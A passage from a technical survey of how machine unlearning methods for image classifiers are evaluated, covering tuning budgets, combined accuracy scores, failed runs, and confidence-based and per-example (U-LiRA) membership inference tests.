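Tuning brought SCRUB and GA within three points of the retrained model on forget and test accuracy, but Sparsity stayed about 12 points below it. SISA, the exact unlearning scheme of Bourtoule and colleagues, trains separate models on parts of the data. It removes the forgotten images completely, but its results differ from the retrained model's by 7 to 14 points because the two are trained differently. A gap from the retrained model therefore doesn't always mean that forgetting is incomplete.

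Tuning against the retrained model has two drawbacks. If researchers choose settings on the same forget set they report, part of the close match between the unlearned and retrained models comes from picking the luckiest result. Also, someone handling a real deletion request has no retrained model to tune against.

Researchers can avoid the first problem by tuning on some forget sets and reporting results on others. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues came close to this. They chose the tilt of their TREW method by forgetting the automobile class and then kept it for all ten classes, so nine of their ten results come from classes that were not used to choose it. An organisation could similarly invent a deletion request, retrain once to find good settings, and reuse those settings for real requests, but this would work only if the real requests resembled the invented one.

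Reusing settings can also cause problems when the code changes. SSD measures a weight's importance by squaring the slope of the loss for each image, then averaging the squares. Lanyon and colleagues found that the reference code instead averages the slopes within each batch before squaring. If two images have slopes of +1 and −1, the correct importance is 1, but the code gives 0 when they share a batch. When Lanyon and colleagues corrected the code but kept the old settings, the variance of forget accuracy between original models rose from 0.1 to 455, equivalent to a standard deviation of 21 points. They describe the corrected version as more stable, but their results support this only for retain accuracy. They also say it still needs tuning.

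Some criteria for choosing settings need no retrained model. SCRUB+R, for example, uses the error on held-out images of the same classes. Becker and Liebig, who consider comparison with a retrained model inapplicable in practice, proposed a score based on how strongly the loss on the forgotten images still depends on the weights:

efficacy score = 1 / (average squared slope of the loss on the forgotten images, summed over all weights)

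Training flattens the loss on the images it uses, so the score is high for memorised images, and forgetting should lower it. Becker and Liebig's results with Amnesiac Unlearning showed that unlearning doesn't always lower the score, and that a lower score doesn't always mean a less successful membership attack. Nobody knows the right value of the score either, so tuning a method for the lowest score could easily make the model forget too much.

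### Tuning budgets and running times

A comparison is also unfair if some methods get many more tuning attempts than others. Hayes and colleagues list the settings they searched for each method. GA has 84 combinations, from four numbers of epochs, seven learning rates and three batch sizes, while SCRUB's full grid has 2,016. If all combinations were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the best of 84 would look about 2.4 standard deviations better than average, and the best of 2,016 about 3.4. A fair comparison gives every method the same number of attempts or the same total computing time, then measures the chosen settings again with new seeds.

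Searching for a method's settings can take longer than the retraining that the method is supposed to replace. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, one run of FT took 6% as long as retraining, and one run of their l1-sparse method took 7%. At 6% each, 84 attempts would take as long as five retrainings, plus one more to produce the model for comparison. The time per request falls if the same settings serve many requests, but a table that lists only the final run leaves out most of the computing time.

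Running times also depend on the implementation. Jia and colleagues attribute FF's slowness partly to a calculation that makes poor use of a graphics processor's capacity for parallel processing. In tests by Lanyon and colleagues, correcting an error in the SSD code, caused by a shortcut that had made it faster, increased its running time from 12 to 373 seconds. Training an original model in those tests took about 16 minutes.

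According to Hayes and colleagues, most papers do little more than show that a method needs fewer weight updates than retraining. A better comparison would include models whose retraining was stopped early. In the time FF takes, a researcher could complete about 90% of the epochs needed to retrain from scratch. The resulting model might be slightly less accurate, but it would contain no trace of the forgotten images.

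Memory matters too, since some methods store extra copies of the model or a record of its training. Andreou and colleagues measure peak memory use along with running time. They also record average processor use and count lower values as better, which is questionable because a method that leaves the processor idle most of the time would score well on this measure even if it took much longer.

### Failed runs

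Some methods occasionally ruin the network. For random forget sets of 10% of CIFAR-10, Fan and colleagues report an unlearning accuracy (UA) of 12.42 ± 19.82 for SCRUB over ten trials, against 5.28 for retraining. Either nine runs at 6.2 and one at 68.8, or eight runs at 3 and two at 50, would produce that mean and standard deviation. In the first case, SCRUB usually comes within a point of the target but fails badly one time in ten. Because the mean isn't close to any run's result in either case, a table with such a large spread should give the individual results, or at least the median and the number of failures.

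Hayes and colleagues discarded failed runs. They kept a SCRUB run only if accuracy was high on the retained images, lower on the forgotten ones, and similar on the forgotten images and a held-out set of the same class. They applied a suitable test to each of the other methods. Excluding failed runs was reasonable because they wanted to show that strong membership attacks succeed even when unlearning seems to have worked, and including broken models could have made the methods look worse than they are.

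In a ranking of methods, the same filter would hide how often each method fails. It would also partly determine the result, because every SCRUB model that passes has a forget accuracy close to that of unseen images. However, the filter needs no retrained model, so a user could apply it and try again after a failure. A benchmark can allow for this by publishing the failure rate and counting the extra time. If a method takes three minutes and half of its runs fail, getting a usable model takes six minutes on average.

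### SUPREME, a pipeline for repeated runs

SUPREME, a software package by Andreou and colleagues, automates much of this work. It trains an original model for each seed and a retrained model for each forget set, applies every chosen method, and compares the results with the retrained model. All methods start from the same original model and forget set under a given seed, so researchers can compare them run by run. The software can spread each stage over several graphics processors, which helps because retraining takes most of the time when there are many seeds or forget sets. Andreou and colleagues compare it with three earlier frameworks for image classifiers, all limited to one graphics processor. Of the three, only *Deep Unlearn*, a ten-seed benchmark, supports repeated runs with different seeds.

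SUPREME includes CIFAR-10 but not SVHN, which users would have to add themselves. It comes with six approximate unlearning methods and measures accuracy, agreement with the retrained model's outputs, distance between weights, membership inference, running time and memory use. The pipeline has no stage for choosing settings, so two laboratories could closely reproduce each other's results while repeating the same unfair tuning.

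The demonstration on face photographs also shows that careful seeding can't correct a problem in the data. With random forget sets, retrained ResNet-18 models correctly labelled 88.3% of the forgotten images and 97.7% of the test images. For a vision transformer, the figures were 90.0% and 98.6%. The two accuracies should be about equal, as they were on CIFAR-10. Both differences are more than three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. A plausible explanation is that some test images were also in the training set. That would fit another odd result here: RL reached 100.00% on test images of the people it was not meant to forget, while full retraining reached 97.41%.

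## Accuracy on forgotten, retained and test images, and how it is combined into one score

Scoring a model starts with counting its correct labels. For a model *M* and a set of images *D*, let

Acc(*M*, *D*) = (number of images in *D* that *M* labels correctly) / (number of images in *D*)

The three standard measures apply this count to the three sets of images:

- Unlearning accuracy: UA = 1 − Acc(*M*, forget set)
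- Retain accuracy: RA = Acc(*M*, retain set)
- Test accuracy: TA = Acc(*M*, test set)

Researchers read every figure against the retrained model's. If ΔUA, ΔRA and ΔTA are the absolute differences between the unlearned and retrained models, the average gap and the tug-of-war score (ToW) are

average gap = (ΔUA + ΔRA + ΔTA + ΔMIA) / 4

ToW = (1 − ΔUA) × (1 − ΔRA) × (1 − ΔTA)

ΔMIA is the difference in the share of forgotten images that a membership inference attack classifies as not in the training data. ToW uses the differences as fractions, so five percentage points count as 0.05.

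Papers use different names and combine different measures. Jia and colleagues call the average gap "Disparity Average". *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) averages four measures for random subsets but five for whole classes. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) and *OFMU* (2025) both use "unlearning accuracy" (UA) for accuracy on the forget set, while most papers use it for the error rate, so a UA of 5% in most papers would be 95% in these two. Both also describe lower values as better, which ignores over-forgetting.

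*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), which concerns models that handle both images and text, notes that the retrained model is an imperfect standard because other models trained only on the retain set could be equally valid.

### Scores on a random tenth of CIFAR-10

*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports these measures for ten methods, tested on ResNet-18 with five random seeds. The paper's own method, SSU, drops the weakest components of each weight update that SalUn makes. SFRON weights its updates by importance, and SEMU restricts them to a few directions. The table gives percentages except for ToW. The paper does not report ToW, so those values come from putting its published means into the formula.

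| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Average gap | ToW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 94.57 | 100.00 | 94.25 | 0.00 | 1.000 |
| SSU | 97.06 | 99.38 | 93.26 | 1.10 | 0.959 |
| SalUn | 97.03 | 99.28 | 93.16 | 1.21 | 0.958 |
| SFRON | 97.26 | 99.79 | 94.13 | 2.04 | 0.970 |
| l1-sparse | 94.81 | 97.16 | 90.76 | 2.38 | 0.935 |
| Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) | 99.48 | 99.46 | 93.31 | 4.31 | 0.937 |
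| Fine-tuning (FT) | 99.91 | 99.95 | 94.11 | 4.42 | 0.945 |
| SEMU | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.61 | 4.54 | 0.942 |
| Gradient ascent (GA) | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.66 | 4.68 | 0.942 |
| Influence unlearning (IU) | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.63 | 4.70 | 0.942 |
| SCRUB | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.69 | 4.71 | 0.942 |

Six of the ten methods still label more than 99% of the images they were meant to forget correctly, so they have forgotten almost nothing. SSU has the smallest average gap, and its lead over SalUn has *p* = 0.034 in a paired test over the five seeds. By the published means, about 70% of that lead comes from the membership figure. SSU's forget accuracy is slightly further from the target than SalUn's.

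### A close match from a damaged model

An unlearned model can match the retrained model's UA for the wrong reason. The next table shows results from Jia and colleagues for the same task, with the l1-sparse version whose penalty weakens during the run. The last column is forget accuracy minus test accuracy.

| Model | UA | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Forget minus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
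| Retrain | 5.41 | 94.59 | 94.42 | 0.17 |
| FT | 6.83 | 93.17 | 90.13 | 3.04 |
| l1-sparse | 5.35 | 94.65 | 91.26 | 3.39 |
| GA | 7.54 | 92.46 | 89.28 | 3.18 |
| Fisher forgetting (FF) | 7.84 | 92.16 | 88.10 | 4.06 |
| IU | 2.03 | 97.97 | 91.33 | 6.64 |

The fine-tuned network (FT) still benefits from having trained on the forgotten images, even though its UA is only 1.42 points from the retrained model's. It is 3.04 points more accurate on the forgotten images than on test images, compared with 0.17 for the retrained model, and this difference is several times the sampling error.

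Incomplete forgetting keeps UA too low, but general damage to the network raises it, so the two errors offset each other. FT lowered accuracy everywhere, including on the retain set, where it fell to 96.61%. If a network with 90.13% test accuracy had forgotten the images, its UA would be near 9.9 rather than 5.4.

The l1-sparse method is a stronger example because its unlearning accuracy (UA) is within 0.06 points of the target, yet its accuracy is 3.39 points higher on forgotten images than on test images.

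### The same two methods in opposite order

Which method ranks first can also depend on the combined score. Fan and colleagues ran nine methods on random forget sets of 10% of CIFAR-10. The values in this table are from their paper, except ToW, which is again calculated from the published means.

| Model | UA | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | MIA figure | Average gap | ToW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
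| Retrain | 5.28 | 100.00 | 94.38 | 12.86 | 0.00 | 1.000 |
| SalUn | 1.48 | 99.98 | 93.95 | 16.19 | 1.89 | 0.958 |
| FT | 5.08 | 97.46 | 91.02 | 10.96 | 2.00 | 0.940 |
| l1-sparse | 4.34 | 97.70 | 91.41 | 9.82 | 2.31 | 0.939 |
| EU-k | 2.34 | 97.52 | 90.17 | 6.35 | 4.04 | 0.907 |
| Boundary expanding | 1.19 | 98.77 | 91.79 | 22.06 | 4.28 | 0.923 |
| CF-k | 0.02 | 99.98 | 94.45 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 0.947 |
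| Random relabelling (RL) | 3.59 | 99.97 | 93.74 | 28.02 | 4.38 | 0.977 |
| Boundary shrinking | 5.72 | 94.29 | 87.45 | 27.15 | 6.84 | 0.874 |
| SCRUB | 12.42 | 88.31 | 83.15 | 22.43 | 9.91 | 0.728 |

CF-k, which barely changes the model, still gets 99.98% of the forgotten images right. On average gap it loses clearly to FT:

- FT: (0.20 + 2.54 + 3.36 + 1.90) / 4 = 2.00
- CF-k: (5.26 + 0.02 + 0.07 + 12.10) / 4 = 4.36

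On ToW it wins narrowly:

- FT: 0.9980 × 0.9746 × 0.9664 = 0.940
- CF-k: 0.9474 × 0.9998 × 0.9993 = 0.947

When the three accuracy gaps are small, ToW is close to one minus their sum, so it ranks methods much as their plain average would. That average also favours CF-k, by 1.78 to 2.03, so multiplying instead of averaging is not the cause.

The order changes because ToW leaves out the membership figure, which accounts for more than two thirds of CF-k's total gap. Zhao and colleagues also define a variant, ToW-MIA, that replaces the forget-accuracy term with the membership term. FT again scores higher than CF-k on ToW-MIA, by 0.924 to 0.878.

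Other methods also change rank depending on the score. RL is seventh of the nine methods on average gap but first on ToW, because its membership figure is 15 points too high while its accuracies are all close to the target. In the results of Bai and colleagues, GA produces no forgetting and has twice the average gap of l1-sparse, but it scores higher on ToW (0.942 against 0.935). Switching from average gap to ToW also moves first place from SSU to SFRON. When a paper reports only one combined score, the choice of score therefore partly determines which method ranks first.

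### Adding unlike quantities

*Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (2025) adopts the average gap because it condenses four indicators into a single value. But the indicators measure different things, so their points aren't equivalent. With a 10% forget set, one point is 50 forgotten images for UA, 100 test images for TA and 450 retained images for RA. One point on the membership figure is also 50 forgotten images, but it reflects a change in how an attack classifies them, and the network may give them the same labels as before.

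Equal weights also do not give the measures equal influence. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, a model that has forgotten nothing can miss the target by at most 5.28 points on UA but by 12.86 on the membership figure, so the membership figure counts more than twice as much in separating forgetting from doing nothing. These ranges change with the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, IU again left forget accuracy almost unchanged, and Bai and colleagues report an average gap of 28.73 for it, compared with 4.70 on CIFAR-10. An average gap of 5 would be poor on CIFAR-10 but better than any they report on Tiny ImageNet.

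Absolute differences also discard the direction of an error. In the table from Fan and colleagues, SalUn's UA is 3.80 points too low, which indicates too little forgetting, while its membership figure is 3.33 points too high, which suggests too much. The average gap counts both only as errors of similar size.

The average gap also counts accuracy above the retrained model's as an error. When Bai and colleagues removed half of CIFAR-10, IU's test accuracy was 3.94 points higher than the retrained model's. A user who mainly wants a good classifier might prefer that result.

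A method's gap from the retrained model can depend on whether results are averaged over runs before or after taking the absolute difference. Fan and colleagues average each measure over their trials first. Bai and colleagues seem to take the difference for each seed first, because their reported gap for l1-sparse (2.38) is larger than the one their mean scores give (2.24). If a method's UA is 2 points below the retrained model's in one run and 2 points above it in the next, averaging first gives a gap of zero, while taking the differences first gives a gap of 2.

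### The untouched baseline

Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table includes the original model before unlearning. Their network is less accurate on test images than the networks in the studies above. GSUO is their own method, and ToW is again calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | ToW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 81.24 | 98.61 | 80.61 | 1.000 |
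| GSUO | 82.25 | 99.50 | 82.08 | 0.967 |
| Original (untouched) | 98.34 | 98.29 | 80.80 | 0.825 |
| EU-k | 98.72 | 98.90 | 81.55 | 0.815 |
| RL | 93.64 | 93.51 | 76.19 | 0.795 |
| IU | 85.44 | 85.03 | 71.20 | 0.750 |

Three of the nine existing methods tested score below the original model, which has had no unlearning applied. EU-k's shortfall is small enough to be noise, but the other two are clear. IU's forget accuracy is only about four points from the target, which would look reasonable in a table that left out the original model. Compared with that model, however, IU lost 12.9 points on the forgotten images and 13.3 on the retained ones, so it damaged the network about evenly and did not selectively forget the images it was meant to.

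How good a score is also depends on what the untouched model scores. Bai and colleagues don't report that score, but GA, IU and SCRUB all kept 100% accuracy on the forget and retain sets, so the untouched model would almost certainly score about the same as they did, with a ToW near 0.942 and an average gap near 4.7. SSU's ToW of 0.959 is then only about 30% of the way from the untouched model's score to a perfect match with the retrained model. By average gap, SSU is about three quarters of the way there. On the low-memorization set of Zhao and colleagues, no method beat the untouched model.

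Adding a row for the original model takes no extra training because that model already exists, but the CIFAR-10 results tables in Jia et al., Fan et al. and Bai et al. all omit it.

A score can fail in the opposite way, by leaving out the retrained model. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* proposes an "unlearning efficiency score":

(drop in forget accuracy) / [(drop in test accuracy) × (drop in retain accuracy)]

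Each drop in accuracy is measured from the original model, and a higher score is supposed to be better. The denominator is close to zero for any method that does little damage, and its sign flips if one of the two accuracies rises. With the percentages from Li and colleagues, GA scores about 2 and the retrained model about −281.

### Individual images behind the mean

Two models can have the same forget accuracy but make different mistakes. The retrained model of Jia and colleagues mislabels about 270 of the 5,000 forgotten images. An unlearned model that mislabelled the same number of entirely different forgotten images would have the same UA, but the two models would disagree on about 540 of the 5,000.

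*Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) describes how a method could match the retrained model's forget accuracy without removing memorised information. The method might raise errors mainly on typical images, which the retrained model labels correctly, and leave the memorised ones alone. Comparing the models image by image is difficult, however. The same paper reports that some images received very different probabilities across several retrained models, so a single retrained model is a poor standard for any particular image.

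*Designing to Forget* (2026) proposes a direct measure, the hard prediction gap, which is the share of test images that the unlearned and retrained models label differently. This gap is at least as large as the difference in accuracy on the same images, because two models that give an image the same label are both right or both wrong. In class-wise forgetting on CIFAR-10, SalUn was within 0.9 points of the retrained model on UA, RA and TA, but the two models gave different labels to 9.76% of test images.

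Much of that disagreement is probably about images from the forgotten class, which neither model can label correctly. In a second test with five forgotten classes, SalUn and the retrained model were both at least 96% accurate on the remaining classes, so they could disagree on at most about 7% of those images, yet their overall disagreement was 25.84%. Two models retrained with different seeds would also disagree somewhat, but the paper compares the retrained model only with itself, which gives 0.00. Without a comparison between two retrained models, we can't tell how much of the 9.76% is a failure to unlearn.

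Zhao and colleagues also counted disagreements with the retrained model, and concluded that the counts support ToW because both measures get worse as memorization rises. This is true within most methods, but the two measures can rank methods differently. On the high-memorization set, the untouched model has the lowest ToW (0.231), yet it disagrees with the retrained model on only 7.3% of images, less than SalUn (8.0%) or RL (12.9%). The two models disagree on more than three quarters of the forgotten images, so the count must include many images outside the forget set. With so many other images included, a complete failure to forget 3,000 images barely raises the overall percentage.

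Accuracy is also a poor guide to a network's internal features. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) tested a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and found that the method with the smallest average accuracy gap had the largest mismatch with the retrained model's internal features on the forget set.

### Why researchers keep using accuracy

Measuring accuracy takes very little computation. In *Designing to Forget*, a ResNet-18 labelled the CIFAR-10 test set in 0.7 seconds, so labelling all 60,000 images would take about four seconds. Only training the retrained model takes much computation, whereas the stronger membership attacks of Hayes and colleagues needed hundreds of networks.

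Readers can also roughly compare a new method's three accuracies with older results when the training recipes are similar. The retrained ResNet-18 models of Jia et al., Fan et al. and Bai et al. reached 94.59%, 94.72% and 94.57% on their random forget sets, and 94.42%, 94.38% and 94.25% on the test set. Results from a specialised attack with its own settings are rarely comparable across papers.

Accuracy can reveal gross failure if researchers report it for all three sets. On Tiny ImageNet, SEMU's retain accuracy was 5.74%, against 99.98% for the retrained model, and its average gap was 68.34. Its forget accuracy was 5.73% and its test accuracy was 5.86%. That difference of 0.13 points is smaller than the retrained model's 0.48, so a table that reported only the difference would make SEMU look nearly perfect.

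## Membership inference tests

Accuracy measures only whether a network's top answer is correct. A membership inference attack also uses the probabilities the network assigns, so it can detect effects of training that don't change any predicted label. For example, a network might label two frog images correctly but assign "frog" a probability of 99.9% for the image it trained on and only 93% for the new one.

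In a benchmark, researchers run the attack on their own models and already know which images were in the training data. If the attack cannot distinguish forgotten images from new ones, the unlearning method may have worked, or the attack may be too weak to tell them apart even when unlearning has failed.

### The confidence-based test

Jia and colleagues describe a common version of the test:

1. Draw equal numbers of images from the retain set and the test set.
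2. Run them through the unlearned model and record its confidence in each, usually the probability it gives to the correct label.
3. Train a simple classifier to separate the retained images from the test images by confidence. With only one number per image, this mostly means choosing a cut-off. Images above it count as training images and images below it as new.
4. Apply the classifier to the forget set.

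The result, which they call MIA-Efficacy, is

MIA-Efficacy = (number of forgotten images classified as new) / (number of images in the forget set)

The numerator is often labelled "true negatives" because, under the benchmark, a forgotten image should no longer count as training data.

The target is the retrained model's value, as with unlearning accuracy (UA). This value is 100% in class-wise forgetting, but when the forget set is a random tenth of the training images, it is 13.12% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on SVHN.

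These low targets show that the attack is weak. The retrained CIFAR-10 model never trained on the forgotten images, yet the attack classifies about 87% of them as training data. It should do about as badly on test images. Even if it classified every retained image correctly, its accuracy on an equal mix of retained and test images would be only (100 + 13) / 2, or about 57%. The network also assigns high confidence to most new images, so a single confidence cut-off identifies only the few low-confidence ones as unseen.

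The name "MIA" in a table also does not identify the test. Hayes and colleagues describe the attack of Jia and colleagues as using entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probabilities, rather than confidence. They also list several other designs:

| Used by | What the attacker learns from | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Graves and colleagues | A separate "shadow" network's outputs on images it did and did not train on | Same as for the retrained model |
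| Kurmanji and colleagues | The unlearned model's losses on half of the forget set and as many test images | 50% accuracy on the other halves |
| Goel and colleagues | The same split, with a separate confidence cut-off for each class | 50% accuracy on the other halves |
| Jia and colleagues | The unlearned model's outputs on retained and test images | Same as for the retrained model |

A value of 50 could therefore be perfect in one table and a large error in another.

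### When the attack contradicts accuracy

The attack and the accuracy figures can give opposite impressions of the same model. The table shows class-wise results, in percent, from Jia and colleagues. The retrained model scores 100 on both measures in every case. "Pruned" means Jia and colleagues removed the smallest 95% of the weights before unlearning.

| Dataset and method | UA | MIA-Efficacy | Recognised but classified as new (minimum) |
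|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, fine-tuning (FT) | 11.48 ± 8.12 | 86.12 ± 9.62 | 74.6 |
| SVHN, FT, pruned | 51.93 ± 19.62 | 99.42 ± 0.51 | 47.5 |
| SVHN, gradient ascent (GA) | 83.87 ± 0.19 | 99.97 ± 0.02 | 16.1 |
| CIFAR-10, FT | 22.53 ± 8.16 | 75.00 ± 14.68 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Fisher forgetting (FF) | 79.93 ± 8.92 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-100, FT | 15.00 ± 4.86 | 66.11 ± 4.53 | 51.1 |

On SVHN, the fine-tuned network still labels 88.52% of the "forgotten" digits correctly, but the attack classifies 86.12% of all the forgotten digits as new. Only 11.48% are mislabelled, so at least 86.12 − 11.48 = 74.6% are both correctly labelled and classified as new. The last column is calculated this way.

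Lowered confidence is a likely reason, although this is inferred, since the paper does not report confidence values. Suppose the cut-off is 99% and the network gives a forgotten image of a 7 a 90% probability of being a 7. The label is correct, but the image falls below the cut-off. Fine-tuning on the other nine digits could easily have this effect, because it keeps the network very confident about the retained images while no training data supports the output for the missing digit.

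This would also explain why MIA-Efficacy is higher than UA in every row. When the model misclassifies an image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 50%, which is almost always below the cut-off. MIA-Efficacy also counts images that the model classifies correctly but with confidence below the cut-off.

The mismatch between SVHN's official training and test sets is a less likely cause. If the attack relied on that difference, it would tend to group the forgotten images with the retained ones, since both come from the training set, and this would lower MIA-Efficacy.

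The pruned SVHN network is the most misleading case. Its MIA-Efficacy is within 0.6 points of the target, but it still recognises almost half of the digits it should have forgotten. Reporting both measures exposes the problem, but good values on both don't prove that a method worked. SalUn did well on both for CIFAR-10 but failed the neighbouring-class test.

The test can also give high scores to models that forget too much. It never compares forgotten images with new ones directly, so it counts a forgotten image with abnormally low confidence as a success. This is how SalUn scored 96% on the worst-case forget set, where the retrained model scored zero.

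### Sensitivity to the attack's training data

The classifier in step 3 is trained on retained and test images, and a small imbalance between their numbers can change the result drastically. In *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five versions of the attack on pruned networks, varying the ratio of retained to test images. Four versions, based on confidence, probability and two kinds of entropy, could produce almost any value from 0 to 1 with the ratio within about 5% of one to one.

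The fifth version uses only whether the network's label is correct. Its result was constant over a range of ratios but jumped to 1 on one side of that range and fell to 0 on the other. To see how this can happen, suppose a heavily pruned network labels 62% of retained images and 60% of test images correctly, and the attack's training data always includes 1,000 test images.

| Retained images | Correct: retained / test | Wrong: retained / test | What the attack learns | MIA-Efficacy |
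|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 620 / 600 | 380 / 400 | Correct means training, wrong means new | About 40% |
| 960 | 595 / 600 | 365 / 400 | Every image is new | 100% |
| 1,060 | 657 / 600 | 403 / 400 | Every image is training data | 0% |

The attack picks the larger group among correctly classified images, and does the same among misclassified images. When the two groups are nearly equal in size, a few dozen images determine which one it picks. All three rows use the same unlearned model.

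Networks with a larger gap between training and test accuracy should be less fragile. For a network with 100% accuracy on retained images and 94.4% on test images, this version of the attack would flip only if there were at least 5.6% fewer retained images than test images. The results from Xiao and colleagues show that a paper needs to state the ratio of retained to test images it used. They don't show that every published MIA figure is arbitrary, because the study tested only pruned networks, some of which had lost most of their accuracy, and reported no error bars. Giving errors on the two groups equal total weight when training the attack would remove the effect in the example.

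### Why one rule for all images is weak

All the attacks described so far are population attacks, which apply one rule to every image, or at most one rule per class. But images differ greatly in how confident a network is about them, whether or not it trained on them. Suppose a network gives the correct label these probabilities for two photographs of dogs:

| Photograph | Network never trained on it | Network trained on it, then unlearned it |
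|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 99% | 90% |
| Unusual dog | 31% | 60% |

The method has lowered the model's confidence too much on the typical dog and too little on the unusual one. An attacker who knows these values for each photograph can identify both as forgotten. No single cut-off can separate them from new images, because the two probabilities for forgotten images lie between the two for new ones. The errors can also cancel out, so that average confidence on the forget set looks right.

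A per-example attack uses a separate rule for each image. Hayes and colleagues built one called U-LiRA by adapting LiRA, an earlier likelihood-ratio attack on ordinary models. U-LiRA tests whether the model trained on an image and then unlearned it, or never trained on it.

### How U-LiRA works

For one image, the attack has six steps:

1. Train many networks on random datasets that include the image, then apply the unlearning method to make each network forget it. Record the probability that each one gives to the correct label.
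2. Record the same probability for many networks that never trained on the image.
3. Convert every probability *p* to φ = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This spreads out values close to 0% and 100%, where small differences matter most.
4. Fit a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) to each group. Call the means and standard deviations μ(forgotten), σ(forgotten), μ(unseen) and σ(unseen).
5. Calculate φ for the model under attack and compare the heights of the two curves at that point:

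   likelihood ratio = *N*(φ; μ(forgotten), σ(forgotten)²) / *N*(φ; μ(unseen), σ(unseen)²)

6. If the ratio is above 1, classify the image as forgotten. Otherwise, classify it as never seen.

*N* is the height of the Gaussian curve. The networks in steps 1 and 2 are called shadow models, because the attacker trains them to learn how the target model is likely to behave. The ratio also gives a membership probability, ratio / (1 + ratio), which should be 50% when unlearning is perfect.

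Suppose that for the unusual dog, φ averages 0.4 in the networks that forgot it and −0.8 in those that never trained on it, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both groups. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 60% and 31%. If the target model gives "dog" a probability of 55%, then φ = 0.2 and the ratio is about 3.8. The attack classifies the photograph as forgotten, with a membership probability of 79%.

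U-LiRA uses this ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test detects more forgotten images at the same false-alarm rate when both distributions are known exactly. U-LiRA only approximates that test, because it uses a single output and assumes that both distributions are Gaussian.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks and chose 40 forget sets for each, so they tested U-LiRA on 10,240 models per unlearning method. Each forget set held 200 images from class 5 (dogs), about 8% of the about 2,500 dog images in a network's training set.

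Half of these models served as shadow models and half as targets. Each of the 5,120 shadow models had a forget set of 200 images, so the average dog image was in about 205 forget sets. After the failed runs were removed, every dog image had at least 128 shadow models in each condition (forgotten, retained and never seen). These models are not fully independent, because they all come from the same 256 trained networks.

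The researchers then tested each target model on its 200 forgotten dog images and 200 dog images it had never trained on, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. For comparison, they ran the attack of Kurmanji and colleagues, the best of the population attacks they tried. That attack had one advantage over U-LiRA, because it was trained on the target model's own outputs for half of the images.

Without unlearning, the population attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB or l1-sparse, the two best methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which suggests that almost nothing remained to detect. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the population attack. For example, if the population attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%.

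The two methods removed part of the signal, because even a score in the low sixties is well below 78%. But the population attack made them look much closer to perfect than they were. Both attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so the population attack, which takes less compute, may be good enough to find the better of two methods, but it is a poor guide to how much privacy that method offers.

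The experiment probably shows these methods under difficult conditions, because training on half the data without augmentation encourages memorisation.

### Images that become more exposed

For each of the 5,000 dog images, Hayes and colleagues compared the membership probability before and after unlearning, averaged over 100 target models that had forgotten the image. Most methods lowered the probability for a large share of the images, while CF-k hardly changed it for most. However, every method raised the probability for some images, making them easier to identify as training data, and an average across images can hide this.

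The likely cause is that methods forget different images at different speeds. SCRUB's stopping point depends on average accuracy over the forget set. When it stops, it may have forgotten some images too much and others too little, and U-LiRA can exploit both errors.

Setting a separate stopping point for each example did not solve this problem. In a test on a language model that had memorised 100 random strings, Hayes and colleagues stopped training on each string once its loss matched the average for models never trained on it. The loss on many strings kept rising anyway, because unlearning the others affected them. U-LiRA's accuracy was above 75%.

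The attack's result also depends on chance. Another test used 100 target models that had all forgotten the same image of a dog and differed only in the order of their training batches. The membership probability averaged above 90%, but it was below 60% for 20 of the models, and the attack gave the wrong answer for ten. The same method and settings could therefore hide a person's photograph well in one run and leave it easy to detect in another.

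Unlearning can also make retained images easier to identify as training data. NegGrad+ did this to nearly 70% of the retained dog images, and SCRUB and l1-sparse did it to more than half. All three methods continue training on the retain set, which gives the network more chances to memorise it. Hayes and colleagues suggest using differential privacy during this training.

Jia and colleagues seem to report the opposite, since their approximate methods leaked less about retained images than full retraining did. Both results could be correct, because Jia and colleagues used a weaker population attack and compared the unlearned model with the retrained model, whereas Hayes and colleagues compared it with the original.

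### Limits of U-LiRA

U-LiRA assumes an attacker who knows the training procedure and the unlearning method, has access to similar data, and can train hundreds of networks. Hayes and colleagues accept that this may be unrealistic in most settings. They argue that a privacy test should still use the strongest attack available, because most papers on approximate unlearning don't specify which attackers their method is meant to stop.

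The full attack requires too much computation for many benchmarks, because researchers have to train the shadow models and then apply every unlearning method to them many times. Using fewer shadow models saves time but makes the estimated means and standard deviations less accurate.

The Gaussian assumption can also make the attack miss an obvious difference. Hayes and colleagues constructed an example in which the values for a forgotten image form two separate peaks but have almost the same mean and variance as those for an unseen image. The two fitted curves nearly coincided, so U-LiRA was right only about 58% of the time. An attack that estimated the actual shapes of the distributions was right nearly 80% of the time. For a real CIFAR-10 image with a skewed distribution, estimating the shape raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%.

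A method could score well on U-LiRA because it produces oddly shaped distributions. Low U-LiRA accuracy is stronger evidence of forgetting than low accuracy for a population attack, but a better attack could still succeed.

### Comparing outputs with those of retrained models

U-LiRA can also give a useless model a perfect score. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an unlearning method that turns every network into a random guesser. Such a network treats forgotten and new images alike, so the attack can do no better than chance, which is the best possible result for an unlearning method.

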